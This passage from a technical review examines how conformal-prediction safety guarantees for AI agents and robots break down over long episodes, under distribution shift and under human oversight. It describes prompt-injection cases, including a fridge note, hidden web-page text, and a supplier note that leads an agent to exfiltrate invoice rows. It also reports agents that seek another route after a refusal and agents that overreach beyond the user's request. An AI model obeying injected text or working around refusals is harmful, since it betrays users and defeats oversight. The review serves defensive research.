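Dependence was also a secondary problem when Lin and colleagues multiplied the model's stated confidences. For maths questions asked in the same conversation, the product averaged 0.840, twice the true success rate of 0.420. Overconfidence at individual steps raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring dependence lowered it by 0.048. Calibrating each step would therefore have removed most of the error. But the chains had only four questions, and in ALFWorld the effect of dependence had nearly tripled by step 20.

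In Kotte's text pipeline, separate calibration gave 86.5% joint coverage. Independent stages would have given 72.9%, so the misses also appear to have overlapped. When Kotte extended the pipeline to six artificial stages, joint coverage fell to about 53%, almost exactly the 0.9⁶ expected from independent stages. Apparently the artificial stages did not share difficult inputs as the real ones did.

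### Stages that cannot be calibrated together

An engineer who can prove that misses at different steps overlap can claim a stronger guarantee for the whole episode. Li studies how much of this overlap can be proved when the stages of a pipeline come from different suppliers and the only data are whether each prediction set contained the right answer. If all the scores are available, Li recommends joint calibration of the kind Kotte uses.

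With two stages, the chance of at least one miss is exactly the sum of the two miss rates minus the rate at which both stages miss together. With three or more stages, Li shows that subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the miss rates gives only a lower bound on the risk. For example, if three stages always miss on the same 5% of inputs, the miss rates add up to 15% and so do the three overlaps, so the formula gives a risk of zero when the true risk is 5%.

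Information about pairs of stages is not enough to solve the problem, so a better formula for combining pairs would not help. Li constructs two three-stage pipelines in which each stage misses half the time and any two stages miss together 27% of the time. Every pairwise correlation in both pipelines is therefore 0.08.

| Stages that miss | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
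| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |
| At least one | 73% | 96% |

If the stages were independent, the risk would be 87.5%, which lies between the two. Knowing every pairwise correlation exactly would not be enough to tell whether the true risk is above or below 87.5%.

A valid upper bound subtracts only some of the overlaps. Draw the stages as points and connect them with as few links as possible, so that every stage is connected and there are no loops. This is called a spanning tree, and K stages need K − 1 links. Then

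P(at least one miss) ≤ (sum of all miss rates) − (sum of the overlaps along the links).

The bound holds because, if we start at one stage and add the others by following the links, each new stage adds at most the misses it doesn't share with the stage it is linked to. For the two pipelines above, the bound is 1.5 − 0.27 − 0.27 = 0.96. This is the true risk of pipeline B, so no bound based only on pairs could be lower.

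For the 100 steps with 1% miscoverage, the bound is low only if misses at linked steps overlap heavily. If all the misses coincide, the bound is 1%, which is exact. If they are independent, misses at any two linked steps coincide in only 0.01% of episodes, and the bound is 99%, far above the true 63% chance of at least one miss. A bound of 5% would require a correlation of about 0.96 between misses at linked steps.

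The engineer also has to measure the overlaps, which takes a lot of data when they are rare. Li proves that the number of audited episodes needed to detect any overlap with 95% probability is about three divided by the overlap rate. For an overlap rate of 0.01%, that is roughly 30,000 episodes, and no other statistical method could reduce the number much.

Li tested the approach on a two-stage system for detecting network attacks. A language model first classifies traffic into one of five categories and then identifies the variant of the attack. Six open models and two datasets gave 12 combinations, each with a 5% error rate per stage, so the union bound was 10%. On one dataset the correlation between the stages' misses was close to zero. On the other it ranged from 0.15 to 0.78.

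| Method | Average bound on the chance of a miss | Improvement on the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 10% | – |
| Joint audit of both stages | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Separate limits for each stage and for their overlap | 9.9% | 0.6% |

The joint audit counts how often either stage misses on fresh labelled data and puts an upper confidence limit on that rate. The other method adds up limits that Li computed separately, each with its own safety margin. The actual miss rate averaged 7.3%, so even the better method recovered only about half of the possible improvement. In five of the 12 combinations, its limit stayed at or above the union bound.

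These gains also depended on the size of the audit, which used 3,500 cases for one dataset and 1,376 for the other. With 397 and 109 cases, the joint audit gave 12.4%, which is worse than using no audit. The comparison slightly understates the audits' value, because their bounds hold with 95% confidence for the particular system that was calibrated, while the union bound here holds only on average over calibration sets. Still, a 14% improvement in a two-stage pipeline is little help with 100 steps, and Li did not test a longer pipeline.

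In an earlier version of the experiment, the correlation between misses at the two stages was close to 1 because the second stage's labels were just renamed versions of the first stage's. With a real second task, the average correlation fell to 0.30. Li then used different models for the two stages, and on the dataset where the correlation was high, it stayed at 0.51. The shared misses came from inputs that were difficult for every model.

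### Mistakes that the agent can repair

That result matters for any agent that relies on a second model to catch errors. In Li's example, two components each miss 5% of the time, and their misses have a correlation of 0.30. Compared with independent components, the chance that at least one misses falls from 9.75% to 8.3%, but the chance that both miss rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. The correlation therefore helps when the steps follow one another and any miss ruins the task, but when the second component is there to check the first, it makes an error almost seven times as likely to get past both.

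So far, a single miss has counted as failure of the whole episode. Lin and colleagues make the same assumption in their propositions and note that it doesn't fit agents that retry a failed tool call or revise a plan. For example, a robot that has picked up the metal bowl may notice the mistake and put the bowl back before switching on the microwave. Recovering this way doesn't change the probability of a miss, but it means the agent can complete the task even after one.

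Suppose the agent repairs a fraction s of its misses, whichever step they occur at. The union bound then applies to the misses that remain:

P(at least one unrepaired miss) ≤ (α₁ + … + α_T) × (1 − s).

For 100 steps at 1%, the right-hand side is 1 − s. An agent that repairs 60% of its misses has a bound of 40%, and reaching 5% requires a repair rate of 95%. Repair can therefore make a long episode with ordinary per-step error rates reasonably reliable, which no measurement of overlap could do. But conformal calibration gives no information about s, so the engineer has to measure it on episodes in which something went wrong. Even if the average repair rate is high, the agent may rarely repair the mistakes that matter most. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person.

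In their ALFWorld experiments, agents that made an error rarely went on to succeed. The first error came about a third of the way through an episode for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. At that step both models' confidence in the action averaged above 84%, which gave little reason to stop and check. In about 60% of the episodes with an error, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before. Yet only 10% of these episodes ended in success for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, which left too few to finish within the 50-step limit. Harder games probably contribute too, since they produce more errors and more failures even if the errors don't cause the failures.

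If only 10% of misses were repaired in time, the 63% for independent misses would fall only to about 60%.

The ALFWorld figures also include episodes that failed without a wrong step. Qwen succeeded in 51% of all its episodes, which implies it failed in roughly a fifth of the episodes with no labelled error. A step that made no progress counted as correct, so an agent could run out of time without a labelled error.

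*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) includes repair in its model. It describes an agent's run as an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves between states until it reaches either success or fatal failure, and it estimates the probability of each move from recorded runs. In an invented example, an agent that is on track has a 2% chance per step of finishing and a 1% chance of going off track. Once off track, it has a 20% chance per step of getting back and a 5% chance of failing for good. Its chance of eventual success is then 91%. If going off track were always fatal, the figure would be 67%.

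The calculation relies on the assumption that the next move depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. In the paper, the results count only when checks of the fit support this assumption. A model that makes more errors after seeing its own earlier errors would violate it, unless the states also recorded past errors. Even a chain that fits well gives an estimate, not a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of the data.

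Another option, which Lin and colleagues consider, is to change the labels so that a step counts as successful whenever the task can still succeed after it. A mistake the agent can repair then doesn't count as an error, and the task succeeds exactly when every step does. But nobody can see during a run whether success is still possible. A labeller would have to restart the agent many times from each step and count how often it recovers, and even then might miss a possible recovery that never happened in the trials.

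### An episode with many filtered texts

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that reads filtered texts. Suppose it uses 20 search summaries in an episode, and conformal factuality ensures that each has at most a 10% chance of containing a false claim. On average, no more than two summaries contain a false claim. If the chance is exactly 10% for each summary, the chance that at least one contains a false claim is between 10% and 100%, or 88% if errors are independent.

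For a 5% limit over the whole episode, the union bound allows each text an error rate of 0.25%. Guaranteeing that rate requires at least 399 calibration texts, and with exactly 399 the threshold is the score of the most convincing false claim in the whole set. A filter that strict would probably delete most of what the agent needs to read.

The engineer could instead calibrate on whole episodes, setting each episode's safe threshold at the score of the highest-scoring false claim in any of its texts. This saves almost no labelling, since 19 episodes of 20 texts contain 380 texts. It allows a lower threshold only if false claims tend to fall in the same episodes. They may well do so, because an agent's searches often concern one topic and a model may repeat the same error about it. But an agent that finds the same false claim in six summaries could treat the agreement as confirmation, and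 so be less likely to notice the mistake.

Per-step guarantees limit the chance of a miss somewhere in the episode to the sum of the per-step miscoverage rates. Establishing a smaller limit requires evidence about how misses at different steps depend on one another, which the per-step guarantees do not provide. A limit on misses also does not determine the probability of harm, because a miss may do no damage and an agent can do damage without one.

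## Does the guarantee hold when the agent changes what it sees next?

Adding up per-step error rates only makes sense if each rate is correct where the agent uses it. The coverage proof requires the new case's score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. An agent's actions can break this condition because they affect what it sees next.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy-induced shift is a change in the agent's inputs caused by its own actions or by a change of policy. Shifts can also come from outside, when tools or users change or when somebody chooses an input to cause an error.

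| Departure from calibration | Kitchen example | What fails in the proof | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions lead to new states | The robot is holding the metal bowl, which never happens in calibration | Single steps are not exchangeable | Calibrate on whole episodes |
| Someone replaces the policy or the model | A new model asks fewer questions | New scores follow a different distribution | Recalibrate, reweight old data or raise the threshold |
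| Tools or users change | The new microwave has different buttons | The same, and nobody knows the new distribution | Recalibrate, or reweight if the change is known |
| An adversary chooses the input | A note on the fridge tells the robot to microwave a fork | The new case is not a random draw | Raise the threshold, if the adversary's influence has a limit |

New states within an episode are the smallest problem for the guarantee. KnowNo's guarantee still holds because an episode counts as a failure once a prediction set misses the correct action, whatever the agent sees afterward. But this argument only works if the calibration episodes would be the same at any threshold, and many controllers behave differently at different thresholds even when they make no mistakes.

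When tools or users change, the remedy depends on what the engineer knows about the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes two earlier approaches. One gives more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that have become more common. It needs an accurate estimate of how much more common they are, and the right answer to a given input must not have changed. This could work if a household starts asking for more breakfasts, but not if "the usual" now means tea instead of coffee. The other uses a threshold strict enough for every distribution within a chosen distance of the old one, so the engineer has to know how far the distribution might move.

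### A safety margin that causes the accident

Replacing the policy can eliminate coverage. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a controller has to keep a position x at or above zero. The controller's model predicts that a command u moves x at velocity u. The true velocity is −(1+x)u, so the model has the direction wrong.

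During calibration the controller always sends the command −0.3. In reality this makes x rise, so every run is safe. The engineer records the largest model error in each run and finds that it stays below about 1.34 in 90% of runs. The engineer then builds a new controller that should stay safe even if the model is wrong by that much. Under the model, this requires a strong positive command, but in reality that command pushes x below zero, so every run is now unsafe.

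Coverage has fallen from 90% to zero. The new commands are larger than the old ones, and the model's error is already at least 2.5 at the start of every run. Without the safety margin, the same controller would have stayed safe.

### Conformal policy control

An agent that changes its policy may not know how the world will respond to an action, but it can know how much more often it will take that action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this knowledge to decide how far an agent may depart from a policy that people already accept as safe. Their method rests on a standard identity:

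average loss under the new policy = average under the safe policy of [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × loss.

Here π₀(a|x) is the probability that the safe policy takes action a in context x, and π(a|x) is that probability for the new policy. If the new policy takes an action six times as often as the safe policy, each recorded loss from that action counts six times.

Suppose a safe kitchen policy asks a person 90% of the time and acts alone 10% of the time. A new policy acts alone 60% of the time. Acting alone goes wrong in 20% of cases and asking never does, so the risk is 2% under the safe policy and 12% under the new one. If the user will accept 5%, the safe policy asks more often than necessary and the new one is too risky.

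Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) at a number β. The capped policy takes each action with probability proportional to the smaller of π(a|x) and β × π₀(a|x).

| Cap β | Acts alone | Asks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 or less | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| 1.33 | 25% | 75% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 40% | 12% |

Nobody knows the true risks in advance, so the method has to find the cap from data:

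1. Run the safe policy and record each context, action and loss.
2. Train a new policy by any method.
3. Starting with a very small β, reweight the recorded losses to match the capped policy. Add an imaginary case with the worst possible loss and a cautious estimate of the new case's weight.
4. Raise β until the weighted average first exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
5. Draw actions from the new policy and reject some of them, so that those that remain follow the capped policy.

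With a cap of 1.33, the program would keep every proposal to ask and 22% of the proposals to act alone. It would draw a new proposal after each rejection. Redrawing takes more computation but no retraining, and the user can change the risk limit later.

The calibration accounts for how the cap is chosen because the search moves upwards through the caps and stops at the first failure. Estimating the risk at every cap and choosing the largest cap that looks safe would be simpler, but it would favour caps whose risk was underestimated by chance.

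The resulting guarantee is slightly weaker than the user's limit:

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures stability, as the expected relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration example replaces another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 14.5%, almost three times the limit. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require the likelihood of the data in every possible order. That is too much to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights in practice.

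The approximation worked well in the experiments. In a simulated version of protein design, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without the cap, over 80% of the proposals soon broke the rules for a feasible sequence. The cap controlled this share, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, a program chose which examples to learn from in three datasets. The cap held rule violations at the 20% limit while prediction error fell. In a search for the maximum of a mathematical function, violations stayed well below a 40% limit with the cap and exceeded it without.

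Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method on medical answers, using it to calibrate a claim filter rather than a policy. The method controls the average share of false claims among those kept. It kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, and often many more.

These risk limits are far higher than anyone would accept for a kitchen fire, and none of the experiments involved an agent using tools over a long episode. The method also has three conditions that are harder for such an agent to meet:

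- **A safe baseline.** The safe policy's true risk must be at most α. Someone has to establish this beforehand, which is difficult when α is very small.
- **Known action probabilities.** The program must be able to compute how likely each policy was to take each action. Many commercial models hide the probabilities this requires.
- **Stable contexts.** The distribution of contexts must stay the same when the policy changes. Even then, the guarantee is an average over contexts, not a promise about each one.

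The last condition fails inside an episode because the robot's first action helps determine the second context. In principle, a whole episode could count as a single action. The world's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the episode's ratio, leaving the product of the step ratios. But if a 50-step episode has a ratio of 1.1 at each step, the product is about 117. A few episodes would then have most of the weight, and the search would tend to stop at a low cap. Rejection, which relies on discarding an answer before anyone sees it, would also stop working because a robot can't discard an episode it has already carried out.

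### When the surroundings react to a new policy

Another approach limits how much the surroundings can change when the policy does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car near a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays more than a radius r away from it. Calibration sets r so that the true path stays within r of the prediction with a chosen probability. But a smaller r lets the car drive closer or faster, and the pedestrian may react by moving differently, which can change the r needed for that probability.

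They update the policy in rounds. In each round, the car drives many times with a fixed policy, and the engineer computes a new threshold q from those runs. The next radius must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.

The last term allows for the shift, with κ limiting how much the prediction error can grow for each metre of change in the radius. Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, and the new data give q = 1.4 and κ = 0.3. The smallest valid radius is then (1.4 + 0.3 × 2)/1.3, or 1.54 metres. Going straight to 1.4 metres would ignore the pedestrian's reaction. If the data stay the same, the radius can shrink to 1.43 metres in the next round.

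With this budget, every round has a calibration-conditional guarantee. The first round needs a radius already known to be safe. The 2026 version of the method, for controllers with an imperfect model, can start from an unsafe radius, but its guarantee then begins in the second round.

In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a 90% coverage target, calibrating once gave 66.8% coverage. Recalibrating every round without a budget gave 87.2%, and adding the budget gave 99.8%. The shift was larger than a comparison with the 90% target suggests, because the calibration-conditional adjustment had already set the threshold at the 198th smallest of 200 scores, which would give about 98.5% coverage on average without a shift. Still, the agent didn't hit an obstacle under any of the three methods.

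The guarantee depends on a Lipschitz assumption, which says that a small change in the car's commands can cause only a proportionally small change in the pedestrian's path. The engineer must also know, or reliably estimate, a limit on that proportion. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not behave this way, since a slight acceleration by the car could reverse the decision. In the 2026 method, the limit also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it may be very loose for long runs. Language-model planners fit the assumption poorly because changing one word in a prompt can completely change the action.

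Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate in rounds, but without a budget. They look for a fixed point, a threshold that produces behaviour for which the same threshold is valid. If each round shrinks the difference between any two starting distributions by at least a constant factor, the process converges to a single fixed point. The safety guarantee applies only at that point, not to earlier rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticise earlier iterative work for this limitation.

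Binny and Dixit tested their method on simulated vehicles that react to each other. A miss means another vehicle was outside its predicted region. A successful run reaches the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Calibration | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Successful runs | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
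| In rounds | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| In rounds, retraining the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so an engineer can't assume that the calibration will err on the safe side after a shift. When Binny and Dixit recalibrated without retraining for three vehicles, the prediction sets started changing again after more rounds, which they take as a sign that the fixed point was unstable. The convergence condition therefore probably did not hold in that experiment.

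### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The idea of a budget comes from research on adversarial inputs. If an attacker can alter an input only slightly, and no permitted change raises the correct answer's score by more than M, then raising the threshold from q̂ to q̂ + M preserves coverage. With the kitchen threshold of 0.62 and M = 0.2, the set would contain every option with a probability of at least 0.18, and the robot would ask more questions.

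This protects against small changes to an input that was originally drawn at random. An attacker who writes the whole input can search for one that the planner gets wrong, so the rank of its score is no longer random. Coverage would then have to hold for each input separately, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee.

A small change is also hard to define for text. A web page an agent reads may contain a hidden instruction of any length. If it can push the correct action's probability from near 1 to near 0, then M is close to 1 and the set must contain every option. Chen and colleagues planted matching errors in the calibration texts, but an engineer cannot do this against a real attacker, who does not reveal the error rate and can change methods after seeing the defence.

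### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate α_t, which they update after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set. A correct set raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine correct sets therefore offset one miss, which keeps the long-run error rate at 10%.

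The proof uses no probability theory. If the working rate falls below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up all the updates gives

|share of misses in T cases − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a starting rate of α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 18,100 cases, the share of misses is within one percentage point of the target. For a 50-step episode the bound is 3.6, which is uninformative because the share can't be off by more than 0.9. A step size of 0.1 would lower the bound to 0.2, but that still allows 15 misses in 50 steps, and the size of the sets would fluctuate much more. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the best possible unless something is known about the starting rate.

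An average guarantee also doesn't control which cases go wrong. A method that returned every option nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time would meet a 10% error target exactly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

Updating once per episode instead of once per step, using whole-episode scores, would bring the share of failed episodes close to α over thousands of episodes, but it still wouldn't bound the chance that the next episode fails. Either way, somebody has to supply the correct answer after each case, which rarely happens when an agent acts alone. The update also lowers the working rate, for example from 10% to 9.55%, only after a miss, so it can't prevent a fire started by the first one.

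### Accurate answers without coverage

A model can remain fairly accurate after a shift and still lose all its coverage. Li took the first-stage traffic classifiers from the network-attack system, each fine-tuned and calibrated on one dataset, and ran them on the other with the same threshold. Testing six models in both directions gave 12 combinations of 2,000 cases each. Miscoverage was 100% in all 12, while accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 78%.

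The models gave their answers probabilities close to 1 on the calibration data, so the thresholds were very strict. On the new traffic, the models gave lower probabilities, even to correct answers. For example, one of the Qwen models needed to give the correct category a probability of at least 0.988, but the highest it gave in any of the 2,000 cases was 0.866.

The failure was easy to detect without labels, because between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. An empty set is always a miss, so with exchangeable data and a target error rate of 10%, at most one set in ten should be empty. Three empty sets in a row would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. A planner that follows KnowNo's rule would ask for help each time a set was empty, but one that falls back on the model's top-ranked answer would carry on without asking.

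Even here, the warning did not cover every error. In one combination, about 4% of the sets (roughly 86) were not empty, and all of them missed the correct category. The threshold was so strict that the model must have been almost certain of each wrong answer.

### Can anyone notice a shift in time?

An engineer who replaces a model knows that the calibration may no longer hold and can collect new data before using it. Li recommends collecting new data over moving a calibrated system to a new environment. To detect unannounced changes, Li suggests tracking the average size of the prediction sets and how often they contain a single answer. This works when a shift makes the model less confident. But if the model becomes confidently wrong, which is what an attacker would aim for, its sets still contain one answer each and look normal.

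Detecting confident errors requires correct answers to compare with. Prinster and colleagues point to conformal martingales, which work like a bet against exchangeability. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new score at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a shift.

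Suppose the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. Even with the best bets for that change, a monitor that uses only hits and misses would need about 67 labelled cases on average to reach 20 units and raise the alarm. If each case is a whole episode, about 13 episodes would go wrong before then, compared with about seven in 67 at the old rate. Monitoring can therefore limit how long a faulty system stays in use, but it offers little protection within a single episode, where one irreversible action may cause harm.

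## Is a correct prediction set the same as a safe outcome?

Suppose nothing has changed since calibration and the coverage guarantee holds. A kitchen fire can still start in two ways. A prediction set may miss the correct action and the robot may do something dangerous instead, or every set may contain the correct action and something else may go wrong. Counting both gives

P(harm) = P(miss) × P(harm given a miss) + P(no miss) × P(harm given no miss).

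The product for episodes with a miss is at most P(miss), which sequence-level calibration keeps at or below α. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ α + P(covered and harmful),

where an episode is covered if none of its sets misses the correct action. Calibration limits the miss rate but gives no information about how often covered episodes end in harm. The table shows what this means for 10,000 episodes, with invented numbers.

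| Robot | Miss rate | Harm after a miss | Harm without a miss | Harmful episodes | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 2% | 50 + 190 | 2.4% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 8% | 50 + 760 | 8.1% |
| A, stricter threshold | 1% | 10% | 2% | 10 + 198 | 2.1% |

Treating the 5% miss rate as the probability of harm overstates the risk for robot A and understates it for robot B. Making the threshold five times as strict barely reduces robot A's harm, because most of that harm occurs in episodes where the prediction set is correct.

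The estimate can be too high because many misses do no damage. If the robot puts the bowl beside the microwave by mistake, the food stays cold and nobody gets hurt. If every option in the set is wrong, KnowNo relies on the person to halt the robot. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that language-model agents often recover from their own errors within a few steps. Lin and colleagues' household agents seldom finished a task after an error, but failing to finish a task isn't necessarily harmful.

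### Errors in perception and movement

Suppose the camera software mistakes the metal bowl for a plastic one, so the planner's description of the scene lists a single plastic bowl. The planner assigns 0.93 to putting it in the microwave. The prediction set contains only that action, so the robot heats the metal bowl without asking.

This counts as a miss if the engineer checks the real kitchen before labelling the action, and camera errors then count towards α. If the labels come from the scene description instead, the action is labelled "correct" and the episode counts as covered. Ren and colleagues leave perception errors to future work.

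Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Such an agent can misidentify a button or misjudge whether to press it. After the agent misreads a screen, a confidence estimate based on the text in its history can be well calibrated and still start from a false premise. A benchmark that records only whether the task succeeded can't distinguish these errors.

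A correct action can also go wrong when the robot carries it out. KnowNo planned 87% of its kitchen tasks correctly but finished only 76%. Some failures, such as dropping an apple, are just a nuisance, but dropping a pan of hot oil could burn someone. The HERACLEs planner, by Wang and colleagues, also assumes perfect movements. They suggest multiplying the model's confidence in an action by an estimate of how likely the robot is to manage it, and calibrating the product, but leave a formal guarantee to future work. This would steer the robot towards actions it can perform, though it would still fail at some of them.

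### Does the person catch the mistake?

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest bringing human error into the calibration. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption for teams of robots. Without it, the bound becomes

P(task fails) ≤ α + P(the person answers wrongly).

KnowNo asked for help in 67% of its kitchen tasks at α = 0.15. If the person helping had answered one question in ten wrongly, the bound on the failure rate would have risen from 15% to 21.7%.

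Studies of people supervising software agents suggest that a figure of one in ten may be optimistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Four groups of 20 volunteers saw different amounts of information.

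| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

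Showing reviewers more information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain because the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in practice, where unsafe requests are rarer and reviewers have less reason to expect one.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. When a model allowed some actions automatically and passed the rest to people, including all seven excessive ones, they approved 46.1% of the seven. Another group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for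 categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that came back to them.

The group with rules isn't strictly comparable with the others, since its members saw only the actions that their own rules required them to review. Not every approval is a mistake, either. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which could do little damage. But 35% to 59% of people, depending on the group, also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

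Some people stop reading the questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only failures, we can't use them to estimate how often approval fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. It also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal, so refusing doesn't always stop them.

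Lowering α may not reduce harm, because it also means more questions for a person to answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which refers more actions to a person can be less safe, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. Suppose that lowering α from 10% to 5% raises the share of tasks with a question from 40% to 70%, and that the extra questions raise the rate of wrong answers from 5% to 12%. The bound on failures, which is α plus the share of tasks with a wrong answer, then rises from 10% + 2% = 12% to 5% + 8.4% = 13.4%.

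Fatigue alone doesn't explain Yan's results, though, because the people with rules saw only 10.9 prompts on average but approved more excessive actions than the people who saw all 18. All of this evidence also comes from requests to approve or refuse. In KnowNo, the person chooses between options, which is harder to do without reading them.

### Correct actions that do harm

A labeller usually marks an action as correct if it does what the user wants. If a user who doesn't know that metal is dangerous in a microwave asks for the metal bowl to be heated in one, the "correct" action may start a fire. A 95% coverage guarantee then means that the prediction set will nearly always include the dangerous action. Liang and colleagues counted unsafe options separately for this reason.

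Steps that are acceptable individually can also add up to something harmful. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so a labeller who sees only this step would call it correct.

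Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into which file, and tested it on 80 violations of this kind. It caught 69 with a record of the earlier steps and 16 without one. Human reviewers also missed some violations that depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two most informative displays.

Sequence-level calibration alone doesn't catch harm that comes from the combined effect of several steps, because it still relies on a separate label for each step. If each step's labeled action looks harmless on its own, the episode can count as covered even when the steps together cause harm. Detecting that harm requires a label or score for their combined effect.

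### Equal error rates, unequal stakes

An overall error rate counts a typo in an email and a wrong bank account equally, so even a low rate can hide a serious problem if the errors occur where they do the most harm.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for tool calls, which consist of an operation and several fields. It considers agents that read untrusted text, such as web pages and emails. This text may reasonably influence the body of an email, but it shouldn't determine the recipient. Each field has a role, such as content, command, credential or target (a recipient or an account). A field is "violated" if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent.

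Suppose a system ensures that violated fields get through at an average rate of at most α, and a share p of all fields are targets. All the violations could be in target fields, so the rate among targets could be as high as α/p. In the tests, about 12% of fields were targets, so a 1% limit on the average would allow violations in about 8% of target fields. To guarantee 1% for targets by limiting only the average, the engineer would have to set the limit at 0.12%.

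Rahman and colleagues instead use conformal risk control with a separate limit for each role:

1. Score each field by how much more closely its value resembles the untrusted text than the user's request.
2. For each role, find the highest threshold at which (violated calibration fields let through + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit, where n is the number of calibration fields with that role.
3. When a field scores above its threshold, replace it with a trusted value if there is one. Otherwise block it or ask a person.

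With 199 target fields and a 1% limit, the threshold may let through one violated calibration field, since 2/200 = 1%. With fewer than 99 fields, no threshold meets the limit. No model had more than 22 calibration fields for credentials, so the method pools credentials with targets and commands. The 1% guarantee then applies only to the pooled average, so the violation rate among credentials could again exceed 1%.

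The experiments replayed recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks that contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. The table gives averages across the models.

| Measure (%) | No defence | One limit for the whole call | Separate limits by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.7 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | 35.1 | 27.4 | 9.9 |
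| Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | 35.1 | 35.0 | 25.2 |
| Harmless fields changed or blocked | 0.0 | 16.4 | 30.6 |

The whole-call method had a limit of 10%, while high-risk roles had limits of 1% or 2%, so part of the difference comes from the stricter limits. InjecAgent shows the averaging problem more clearly. With one model, the whole-call method let through violations in 2.9% of all fields, within its 10% limit, but it let through every attacked target field.

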